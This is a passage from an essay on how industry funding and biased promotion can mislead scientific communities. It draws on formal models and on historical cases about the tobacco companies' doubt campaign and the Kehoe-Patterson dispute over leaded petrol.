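Sound research on one cause of a problem can mislead a rational person about another, because evidence for one cause leaves less for the other to explain. Suppose a health official thinks there is an even chance that a town's residents drink a lot of sugary soda and, independently, an even chance that they get little exercise, and that either would be enough to raise obesity. When obesity rises, the official uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of heavy soda drinking from 1/2 to 2/3. Then a sound study shows that the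 residents hardly exercise. This fully explains the obesity, so the probability of heavy soda drinking falls back to 1/2. If the residents do drink a lot of soda, the study has moved the official away from the truth, even though the evidence was accurate and the official reasoned correctly.

A larger or better study of exercise would only strengthen the effect. The official would need someone to study soda as carefully as the company's grantees studied exercise.

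### Favouritism in promotion

Researchers can also sustain a false belief through their decisions about whom to promote. Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, take their idea from experiments in which entomologists put two species of flour beetle in a jar. One species always died out, but not always the less fit one. The beetles ate the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species gained a lead tended to increase it.

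In their model, tenured scientists hold either a new theory, which is closer to the truth, or an old one. They train students who share their theory, and a randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Students who hold the new theory tend to do better work. Let $J$ be the gap between the two groups' chances of tenure under a fair judge. Judges also favour their own side, raising the chance of a candidate who agrees with them by $\varepsilon$ and lowering that of one who doesn't by the same amount. If $\sigma$ is the share of tenured scientists who hold the new theory and $\lambda$ is the rate at which they train students, the share changes at the rate

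$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = \lambda\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\bigl[J + 2(2\sigma-1)\varepsilon\bigr].$$

When $\varepsilon$ is at most $J/2$, the bracket can't be negative, and the new theory always wins in the end. With stronger favouritism, the new theory dies out if it starts below the share

$$\sigma^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{J}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

Suppose fair judges would give tenure to 60 percent of candidates with the new theory and 50 percent of those with the old one, so $J$ is 0.10. Favouritism of up to 5 percentage points does no lasting damage. At 10 points, the new theory needs the support of a quarter of tenured scientists to survive. If only a tenth support it, its candidates get tenure 52 percent of the time and their rivals 58 percent, although the rivals' work is worse on average.

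So slight favouritism is dangerous only where tenure decisions barely distinguish good theories from bad ones. In a field with decisive experiments, $J$ is large and only extreme bias would be dangerous. Akerlof and Michaillat give Galileo's telescopes as an example of a sudden improvement in the evidence that helped a true theory to spread. The evidence on existential risk from AI is indirect, which makes that question more vulnerable to slight favouritism than questions that experiments can settle.

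The basic model does not include money, but an extension shows how it could affect the outcome. If holders of the old theory train students faster than their rivals, the effective value of $J$ falls. In the example above, funding that let them train 20 percent more students would reduce it to zero, and any more than that would let the old theory win even if every judge were fair.

### Evidence that keeps arriving

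Most of these models assume that the interested party has an endless supply of ambiguous evidence. In two others the supply is limited, and the scientists usually recover from being misled.

In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) give simulated scientists the real record of global temperatures from 1950 to 2017. All agents start with a credence of 1 percent that the climate is changing. Every year they look at the recent trend, update their credence, and discuss the trend with one another. A minority of contrarians looks only at the last three years and interprets every trend with a bias against warming. Agents who looked at short trends without this bias came to believe in warming, so it is the bias that keeps the contrarians unconvinced.

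When contrarians made up 3 percent of the agents and 3 percent of the voices in the discussion, they had almost no effect on the scientists. Larger or more vocal minorities delayed the consensus, but none prevented it, even when contrarians were 20 percent of the agents and did half of the talking. In Xie and colleagues' model of committed minorities, 10 percent was enough to convert everyone. Lewandowsky and colleagues attribute the difference to the independent evidence that kept reaching the scientists.

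The simulated public got its information only from other agents. It failed to reach the scientists' conclusion only when contrarians had far more than their share of the communication, up to half of it. Real Americans accepted climate change much earlier than the simulated public did. The agents are too easily convinced because they treat each year's 15-year trend as new evidence, even though it shares 14 years with the previous one.

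In *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, Schöppl objects that bandit models reduce science to a single repeated comparison, which suits drug trials better than most research. In Schöppl's alternative model, 30 agents exchange arguments about a hypothesis. They can discover nine facts, some informative and some not, and they know how each fact bears on the hypothesis. A quarter of the agents serve an industry. In one version, these agents steer their research towards the least informative facts, which temporarily crowd out better arguments. In the other, they share only facts that point to the wrong conclusion, and between the 10th and 50th steps the community's average error is roughly twice that of a community with no industry agents.

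Most of this damage is temporary, because there are only nine facts to uncover and even the industry's agents help uncover them. Schöppl calls these assumptions optimistic and expects larger effects in reality. Even a temporary error can serve a company's interests if governments decide before the scientists recover.

### What the models can show about history

The agents in most of these models are careful only in that they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the results they see. They don't ask why they are seeing those results. A policy maker who knew that a propagandist forwarded only misleading studies could disregard them, and in the worked example could then learn the truth from a single scientist. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that policy makers might adjust for filtered evidence, but note that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation.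 Real readers are probably somewhere between these agents and a policy maker who knows exactly what is being filtered, since they often know that someone is filtering the evidence but not who or how much.

Weatherall and colleagues built their model partly to settle whether the tobacco companies' propaganda about science delayed regulation. A long delay followed the campaign, but it might have happened anyway, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies gave money to politicians. With a model, the researchers could leave out both influences and show that selective sharing could mislead policy makers by itself. They accept that modelling alone can't establish that this happened, but argue that the model and the companies' documents together give strong reasons to think it did.

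The model doesn't seem to justify such a confident claim about tobacco. The modelers chose its numbers to explore how it behaves, partly according to what their computers could handle, and didn't estimate them from the tobacco studies. In their results, selective sharing works best when the true effect is small, whereas smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over. Sound studies of smokers should seldom have suggested that smoking was harmless, so the tobacco companies would have needed other material to share, such as research on other causes of cancer.

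The heart-drug case fits Holman and Bruner's model better. The historical record shows the companies' funding decisions and the spread of the method they preferred. It can't show whether the money also changed what the funded researchers believed. The model makes that question less important, because the same funding decisions could have misled the field even if the money changed nobody's mind.

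## Tobacco: doubt about smoking and disease

For more than forty years, American cigarette companies kept open the public question of whether smoking causes disease, partly by paying for sound research on other subjects.

### The evidence and the Frank Statement

Lung cancer among British men over 45 increased sixfold between 1930 and 1945, according to Berridge, in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared hospital patients who had the disease with similar patients who didn't. Of 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers. Of 649 men without it, 27 were. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high among the men with cancer:

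$$\frac{647/2}{622/27} \approx 14.$$

The danger had been easy to miss, perhaps because 96 percent of the men without lung cancer smoked too. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reached similar conclusions in the United States, and by late 1953 newspapers were reporting that tobacco tar caused tumours in mice.

That December, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, as PBS's *A Council of War* recounts. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Its president, John Hill, thought people would dismiss a flat denial as self-interested and that the companies would do better to demand more science, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*. A document from that year in the firm's files described the task: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it".

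On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. The text, which *TIRC Announced* reproduces, begins with the mouse experiments and calls the link to cancer a theory. The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to cooperate with public health officials. They also cited distinguished authorities who saw no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, though some of them had said that the idea might have merit and needed more research.

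### How the research programme chose people and projects

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, to keep their promise of research. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from the floor below the firm's offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

The companies advertised the scientific advisory board that awarded the grants as independent, but they had picked its members. No original member was known to favour the view that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Two later members received grants from the programme in every year they served. In 1977 the president of American Tobacco complained that combining such roles was "hardly compatible with the administration of an objective and independent grant program". The committee's associate scientific director, Robert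 Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that he was therefore able to pass on the sugar industry's methods, though his change of job is thin evidence that he did.

Clarence Cook Little, the board's first chairman, explained its choice of projects while testifying in a lawsuit in 1960. He said the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He had refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals. The committee didn't sponsor epidemiology either. These rules excluded nearly every kind of study that could have counted against cigarettes. The rule about smoke was also circular, because it required proof that smoke caused cancer before the committee would study whether it did.

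Most of the money went to research with little bearing on smoking. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the council, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. The vast majority of those surveyed believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases. So although the companies had chosen sceptics for the board, they had neither selected these scientists for doubting the danger nor bought their opinions. It was enough that the research concerned something else. The director of research at Philip Morris described the purpose in 1970, writing that the industry was interested in "evidence which we believe denies the allegation". Notes from a 1978 meeting of company officials show that they valued the council mainly for public relations.

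The industry's lawyers had a separate research budget. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (Kessler 2006), the opinion in which a federal judge later ruled against the companies, has long sections on the lawyers' part in "special projects", the special accounts they controlled, and the development of witnesses for trials.

The companies could then point to this research in advertisements, press releases and speeches as a sign that the question was still open. They even used it in letters to schools. In 1990 R.J. Reynolds wrote to the principal of an elementary school that scientists didn't know what caused the diseases reported to be associated with smoking, and encouraged the principal to share this with the fifth grade.

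Company executives also accused their critics of self-interest, though their own interest was far larger. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, the source notes to a book, quotes the head of R.J. Reynolds as saying in 1953 that a startling claim about health was one of the best ways for a doctor to get publicity.

In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's lobbying body, described the industry's strategy of nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer thought the public now had too few "ready made credible alternatives" to smoking as the cause of lung cancer, and proposed publicising two. One was that smokers differ constitutionally from other people, and that whatever inclines them to smoke might also make them ill. The other was that the diseases blamed on smoking have many causes, an idea that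 suited distraction research.

### The 1964 report and the 2006 ruling

Official bodies began to accept the link well before the companies' campaign ended. In June 1957 the head of the US Public Health Service, Surgeon General Leroy Burney, said that the evidence pointed to a causal relationship. Britain's Medical Research Council reached the same conclusion that month. In 1962 an article in The Atlantic Monthly listed seven bodies that regarded the relationship as established, including the World Health Organization and the National Cancer Institute of Canada.

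Burney's successor, Luther Terry, wanted findings that would be hard to dismiss. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, he let the Tobacco Institute propose committee members alongside medical organisations and federal agencies, and ruled out anybody who had already taken a position on tobacco. The ten members and more than 150 consultants spent 14 months reviewing over 7,000 articles. They concluded that smokers had a 70 percent higher death rate than non-smokers, and that average smokers had nine to ten times the risk of lung cancer. Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit its effect on the stock market and get it into the Sunday papers. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets the following year.

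The companies went on denying that smoking causes disease. In 1971 the chairman of Philip Morris said on television that "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous". In October 1999 the company acknowledged on its website an overwhelming scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. Four months later, in a letter sent on its behalf to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

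A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. In August 2006, after a seven-year case brought by the Justice Department, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken federal racketeering law and had for decades "falsely denied, distorted and minimized" the harm of smoking. The ruling also barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding the dissolved bodies in another form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. An appeals court had restricted the available penalties, so Kessler's other sanctions were minor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In 2009 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the manufacturers' liability but ordered the case against the trade organisations dismissed.

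### What researchers, doctors and the public believed

The best evidence that the campaign didn't persuade specialists comes from the industry's own scientists, who had no financial reason to exaggerate the danger. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco reported on visits to leading researchers in the United States and Canada, some of whom worked in the industry. All but one believed that smoking caused lung cancer. By 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, was calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence in their favour "scant".

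Historians still disagree about when scientists reached a consensus on smoking and lung cancer. Allan Brandt has testified that American scientists reached it in the mid-1950s and that only the companies kept the controversy alive. Colin Talley and colleagues argue that the scientific dispute was legitimate until the 1964 report. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, objected that a correlation doesn't prove a cause, and that in Doll and Hill's data smokers who inhaled seemed to get less lung cancer than those who didn't. Fisher advised a committee set up by the British tobacco manufacturers, but Berridge attributes his opposition partly to statistical principle and partly to a libertarian dislike of health propaganda.

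The historians have conflicts of interest too. Brandt gave that testimony for the government in its case against Philip Morris. Talley and a co-author had worked for law firms that defended tobacco companies, though they have since withdrawn their support for the industry's legal positions. In *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006), the historian Robert Proctor, who has been an expert witness for plaintiffs, accuses historians hired by the industry of helping it argue both that everybody had always known cigarettes were harmful and that doctors had honest doubts long after the 1950s.

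Kessler's opinion doesn't fully support either side. Kessler ruled against the companies but found that scientists had not reached consensus between 1953 and 1964, although the evidence kept growing. If most leading researchers were convinced by 1958 and a careful official review settled the matter in 1964, much of the disagreement between these accounts is about how many of the remaining sceptics had to be persuaded before the word "consensus" applied.

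Ordinary doctors were much less convinced than the specialists. In other work, Proctor cites a 1960 American Cancer Society poll in which only about a third of American doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and about 43 percent smoked regularly. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* notes that many doctors had seen cigarette advertisements in medical journals.

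Looking back, Doll gave three reasons for the resistance besides the companies' influence. So many doctors and scientists smoked that it was hard for them to see tobacco as a major threat. Few had learned to trust epidemiology for anything except infectious disease. And they often expected a cause of disease to behave like a germ, so they took the existence of lung cancer in non-smokers as evidence that smoking couldn't be the cause. All three could make doctors doubt the evidence even if they had never heard of the Frank Statement, and could make those who had heard of it more receptive to it.

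Public opinion hardly moved at first. In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. In 1958, even after the official statements of 1957, only 44 percent told Gallup that smoking caused cancer. By 1968 the figure was 78 percent. The companies kept campaigning throughout that decade, so the doubt they spread seems to have been much less effective once there was a prominent official verdict. But people can accept that smoking causes cancer without taking the danger seriously. In 1977 the psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission that almost half of current smokers had not fully accepted that smoking was dangerous.

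### Reviews of passive smoking

When researchers began to ask whether second-hand smoke was harmful, the tobacco companies responded much as they had to research on smoking itself. The European Environment Agency describes how, from the 1970s, the industry influenced the collection, interpretation and spread of data on second-hand smoke. This harm was easier to obscure than the harm from smoking itself because the effect is smaller, as the simulation of the tobacco strategy would predict. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

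In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) measured how closely authors' conclusions followed their ties to the tobacco industry. They collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing its authors or the study's hypotheses, and helped classify its conclusion. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

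| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Not known to be affiliated | 75 | 10 (13%) |
| All | 106 | 39 (37%) |

The odds of finding no harm were $(29/2)/(10/65) \approx 94$ times as high for affiliated authors. When Barnes and Bero controlled for the article's quality, peer review status, topic and year of publication, the odds ratio was still 88, and none of these other factors was significantly associated with the conclusion. Only two affiliated reviews found harm, so the estimate is very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, though even an odds ratio of 16 is a very large effect.

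Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry were about seven times as likely as other authors to conclude that passive smoking was harmless (94 percent against 13 percent). The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported the difference as "88 times more likely", which confuses odds with probability.

The study can't show whether money changed anyone's mind. If the companies found the few researchers who already doubted the harm and paid them to write reviews, the results would look the same. Either way, a reader who picked one of these reviews at random had a 37 percent chance of getting one that called passive smoking harmless, compared with 13 percent if they picked from the unaffiliated reviews alone. The reader usually couldn't correct for this, because three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding.

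Newspapers and magazines also presented the question as open. Of 272 articles about passive smoking published between 1981 and 1994, 62 percent concluded that the research was controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies they cited came from industry-sponsored projects or publications, but just over half of the newspaper articles quoted an industry representative. Articles in magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were more likely to conclude that the research was controversial than articles in magazines that did not.

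### How much the campaign caused

Governments had many reasons not to act on smoking, and some historians think those reasons would have caused most of the delay even without doubt about the science. In the United States, tobacco companies had influence that didn't depend on scientific argument. *Conflicts of interest and the role of governments in tobacco control* describes how lobbying and campaign donations give tobacco companies direct access to lawmakers. Millions of voters were also attached to smoking, which turned out to be addictive, though even the 1964 committee called it a "habituation".

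Britain is the best available comparison, because Berridge finds that its tobacco industry relied on close relations with government and didn't mount an American-style public relations campaign in the 1950s. British politicians still delayed. Tobacco supplied 16 percent of central government revenue in 1950. Iain Macleod, the health minister, wrote privately that "the Welfare State and much else is based on tobacco smoking", and chain-smoked through the press conference where he discussed the link to cancer. Harold Macmillan, then in charge of the budget, wrote in his diary that he hoped an official warning wouldn't stop people smoking. Ministers also worried about frightening people with talk of cancer and about telling adults how to live.

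Ministers were even more worried about air pollution. In 1957 the Medical Research Council planned to say that pollution might cause up to 30 percent of lung cancers, and a cabinet committee asked it to reconsider. The published statement gave pollution a "relatively minor" role compared with smoking. Ministers had scientific grounds for their request, since they thought Doll and Hill's data showed little difference in risk between non-smokers in London and in the countryside. Still, a government with a political stake had got an expert body to change its wording, and the change made smoking look worse.

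The two countries then regulated cigarettes at roughly similar speeds. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965, several years before the United States, but didn't put warnings on packets until 1971, six years after Congress required them. If the American campaign had been the main cause of delay, Britain would probably have been clearly ahead.

The comparison is imperfect because the British companies also tried to influence the debate. They gave the government £250,000 for research, submitted their own statistician's criticisms of Doll and Hill to official advisers, and set up a research committee after Little visited from America and recommended one. The Atlantic calculated that the industry spent £38 million on tobacco advertising between 1956 and 1960, while local authorities, whom the government had made responsible for warning the public, spent £3,624 on educational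 material about smoking. Britain therefore shows that delay didn't require Hill & Knowlton, but it can't show what would have happened without an interested industry.

Historians who blame the campaign rely heavily on the companies' internal documents, which show that company scientists recognised the danger early and that executives promoted doubt deliberately. Rodgman wrote in 1962 that Reynolds had left many of its findings on cigarette smoke unpublished because they concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material it could patent. Panzer wrote in his memo that the strategy had worked in lawsuits and "on the political front". This is some evidence that the strategy had an effect, and Panzer was in a good position to know. But he was a lobbyist assessing his own lobby's work, and he added that the strategy was rapidly failing as public relations.

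The documents are much better evidence of what the companies intended than of how long they delayed action. The campaign doesn't seem to have changed what leading researchers believed, and British experience suggests that American governments would have been slow to act in the 1950s even without it. It probably had more effect on doctors and the public before 1964, while no prominent official review contradicted it, and in the courts, where its effect lasted much longer. Nobody has reliably estimated the size of either effect.

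## Leaded petrol: one industry-funded laboratory sets the standard of harm

The makers of leaded petrol, unlike the tobacco companies, seem to have shaped what specialists believed. From the 1920s to the 1960s, most American specialists thought the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural and harmless. Nearly all the measurements behind that belief came from one laboratory, funded by the companies that made and sold the lead additive.

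### A new fuel and a disaster

In December 1921, researchers at a General Motors laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that tetraethyl lead made a petrol engine run more quietly and powerfully (The Conversation, *A century of tragedy*). Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). The companies selling it called it "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" off the label.

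Scientists already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. An official there objected that a study might take a year and suggested relying on industry for the data. When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the manufacturer DuPont about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the companies had considered it seriously but that "no actual experimental data has been taken".

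General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation asked for the right to approve them, and the Bureau agreed.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Workers had also died at the DuPont and General Motors plants. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) puts the known deaths at 13 to 15, while *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik) puts them at 17 or more. The day after the fifth man died in New Jersey, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that found no danger in the exhaust from leaded petrol.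 New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned the fuel anyway.

Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department also helped the companies by writing the unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that belittled their critics. Hayhurst was secretly a consultant to Ethyl, and sixty years later the journal's editors found that he had been on its editorial committee at the time, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund. In a private letter, he sympathised with a colleague who thought lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". He seems to have held this view sincerely, not because Ethyl paid him, though it suited the company.

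### Who had to prove what

Cumming called a conference of industrialists, doctors and labour representatives for 20 May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, accepted that conditions could be controlled in a factory but asked how anyone was going to control the whole country.

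Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old doctor at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before, responded for the industry. He promised that the company would stop distributing the fuel at once if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public, but he argued that nobody should throw away something so useful "on the basis of opinion". The medical director of a New York hospital that had treated the poisoned workers proposed the opposite rule, that the companies should withhold the fuel until somebody conclusively showed it was not poisonous.

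These rules differ in what happens while nobody knows whether the fuel is harmful. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on work by Alan Loeb, who named Kehoe's version the "Kehoe rule". The rule would look wise if the fuel turned out to be harmless. If it turned out to be harmful, the public would breathe the lead during the long time it took to prove it. Ethyl did well in either case. Nobody could enforce Kehoe's promise, and nobody had said how much evidence would be enough to show a danger.

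Most of the public health experts at the conference accepted something like this rule of waiting for proof of harm. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics gave no grounds for a ban. The rule had some justification, because nobody can prove a substance safe in every respect, as an editorial defending leaded petrol was still pointing out in 1975. But the rule protects people only if someone competent is looking for harm.

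For a few months, someone was. Ethyl suspended sales, and Cumming appointed a committee of university scientists, paid from public funds. It studied 252 men:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 |

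In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel. It also warned that wider use might create dangers its study couldn't detect, and that even the slight storage of lead it had observed might eventually cause disease. Two years of driving in a city where few cars burned leaded petrol couldn't show how a child would be affected by growing up where nearly all cars burned it. The committee urged Congress to fund further research.

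Congress never funded further studies. Kehoe wrote that, because the committee had found no immediate danger, the studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the supervision of the Public Health Service. Ethyl went back on sale in 1926, and Kehoe did the studies.

### How Kehoe reasoned

Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl in 1925 and ran the Kettering Laboratory in Cincinnati from its founding in 1930 until 1965. Industry built and equipped the laboratory and paid all of Kehoe's salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. In a letter to the university's president, he described the laboratory as "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead.

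His case that leaded petrol was safe had four steps:

1. *Lead is natural in the body.* Kehoe found it in the blood of men at the Dayton plant who didn't handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated plant, he tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too.
2. *The body gets rid of it.* Volunteers at the laboratory saved an exact duplicate of everything they ate and drank, including cocktails, and all their urine and faeces, in some cases for more than four years. The lead going out roughly matched the lead going in.
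3. *Below a threshold it does no harm.* Kehoe never saw a case of lead poisoning in anyone with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, or 0.8 parts per million.
4. *Critics must therefore show damage.* Ordinary Americans had about 0.25 parts per million in their blood, so anyone who thought they were in danger had to produce people whom lead at that level had made ill.

The first step depends on a control group, meaning people without the exposure under study, whose results show what is normal. Both of Kehoe's groups were exposed to lead. The Dayton men breathed the air of a lead plant, and the Mexican villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes and dismissed it. Lead in the laboratory's chemicals, instruments and air also raised every reading.

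Suppose, using invented figures, that a traffic policeman has 0.40 parts per million of lead in his blood. Compared with a control at 0.25, he has 1.6 times the normal amount and seems to be in little danger. But if people without any industrial exposure would have had 0.01, he has 40 times the natural amount. Testing another thousand policemen against the same controls would make the figure of 1.6 more precise but would not correct it.

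Kehoe counted people as free of lead poisoning if a skilled and experienced physician could detect no symptom or objective sign of it. Much of his evidence came from working men. This standard helped protect them from severe poisoning, but it couldn't reveal an injury too subtle for a doctor to notice, or one that mainly affected children.

### A geochemist finds the error

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to the subject by accident while measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. Some of his minerals contained only millionths of a gram of lead, so lead from the air and laboratory chemicals kept ruining his results. He filtered the air, purified the water and reagents, made everyone wear gowns and masks, and then asked where the stray lead was coming from.

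*Lead Pollution*, an essay the geochemist Patterson wrote in about 1968, explains how he estimated the natural level of lead in the body. Plants and animals take up useful light metals such as calcium more readily than heavy ones, so the ratio of heavy metal to calcium falls at each step of the food chain. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Patterson used the decline of barium, another heavy metal, along the food chain to calculate that an uncontaminated mammal would contain about 500,000 times as much calcium as lead. On that basis, a prehistoric adult would have carried about 2 milligrams of lead in total, compared with several hundred in the average American.

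Patterson published his argument in the *Archives of Environmental Health* in September 1965. He claimed that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", as Caltech's *Getting Lead Out* recounts, and insisted that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were only typical. The average American's blood lead was less than a third of Kehoe's threshold for poisoning, but at least 25 times the natural level, which Patterson estimated at below 0.01 parts per million.

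The estimate of natural lead in people was a calculation, and Patterson wrote in the later essay that nobody yet knew the natural levels in different parts of the living world. Direct evidence came from old and remote samples. He and his colleagues cut Greenland ice into datable layers and found that lead in recent snow was about 500 times the natural level and had tripled in the two decades from about 1940. He also analysed mummies from before the Iron Age and tuna from deep in the Pacific. These samples could serve as the unexposed controls that Kehoe's studies lacked.

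Kehoe had reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publication so that others could see the paper's faults. Someone trying to suppress evidence would be unlikely to do that, which suggests that Kehoe believed his own results.

Patterson's funders reacted differently. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson recalled that visitors from Ethyl had tried to "buy me out through research support", and that his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then ended. He also said that Caltech trustees had tried to get him fired. The essay from about 1968 mentions the loss of the Petroleum Institute's money, so that part doesn't depend on his memory 27 years later, but all of this is Patterson's own account. The Petroleum Institute contract also means that Patterson, who exposed the error, had been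 taking oil money himself.

### The Senate hears both men

In June 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie held hearings on air pollution. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, testified that low doses of lead might have subtle but serious effects, especially on children and pregnant women. On 9 June, Kehoe told the senators that no other health problem in air pollution had been studied so intensively for so long.

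Muskie asked how Cincinnati could have far more cars than thirty years earlier and no more lead in its air. Kehoe credited better control of coal smoke and easier traffic flow. He eventually conceded that more cars would put more lead into the atmosphere as a whole. Patterson testified the following week and pointed out that the back of the page Kehoe had quoted contained figures from a national sampling network, which showed lead in Cincinnati's air rising.

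Needleman's account of the hearing makes Kehoe sound more certain than he was. In it, Muskie asks whether Kehoe is certain that lead does no harm below the level of poisoning, and Kehoe replies that he has more experience than anyone else alive. In the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Hearings Before the Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution* (1966), he began his answer with "Not certain about it" and said he was talking about probabilities. When asked again whether medical opinion agreed with him, he said there was no consensus on the point and wouldn't be for a long time.

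Specialists began to change their minds, sometimes without new data. In 1965 California's health department joined the Public Health Service, Kehoe and the industry in a survey of three cities that found no cause for alarm. Patterson persuaded the governor to order a second look, and in 1967 the department concluded from the same data that leaded petrol was the source of the lead in city air and had raised lead levels in city dwellers' blood.

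Industry scientists kept their influence for a few more years. The National Academy of Sciences left Patterson out of its review of airborne lead for the Environmental Protection Agency and made Kehoe a consultant. A DuPont scientist who had long maintained that tetraethyl lead was harmless drafted two important sections. The report, published in 1972, found no conclusive evidence that lead at the concentrations usual in city air added to the lead in people's blood. The Academy put Patterson on its next committee, and in 1980 it printed his dissent as a separate chapter.

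### Children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, the doctor who later wrote about Kehoe and Patterson, tested for the kind of harm that Kehoe's threshold couldn't reveal. Blood mainly shows recent exposure to lead, but teeth store it for years. For a study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979, Needleman and colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels with 100 whose levels were low. None had shown symptoms of lead poisoning. The high-lead children scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the parents' intelligence. Teachers who didn't know the lead levels also rated children with more lead in their teeth as more distractible and disorganised.

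A gap of 4.5 points in an observational study is open to reasonable doubt, since poorer families tend to have both more exposure to lead and other disadvantages. The psychologist Claire Ernhart, who had received research money from the lead industry, argued that the team had not controlled for these properly. In 1983 a panel convened by the Environmental Protection Agency decided that the study neither supported nor refuted the claim, though the agency later relied on the study after further analysis. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for the defence in a lawsuit over lead pollution. A University of Pittsburgh hearing board cleared him of misconduct in 1992, and federal investigators did the same in 1994, though they found errors in the work.

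Later research supported Needleman's finding, and by 1998 better studies had found effects on children at lower and lower levels of lead.

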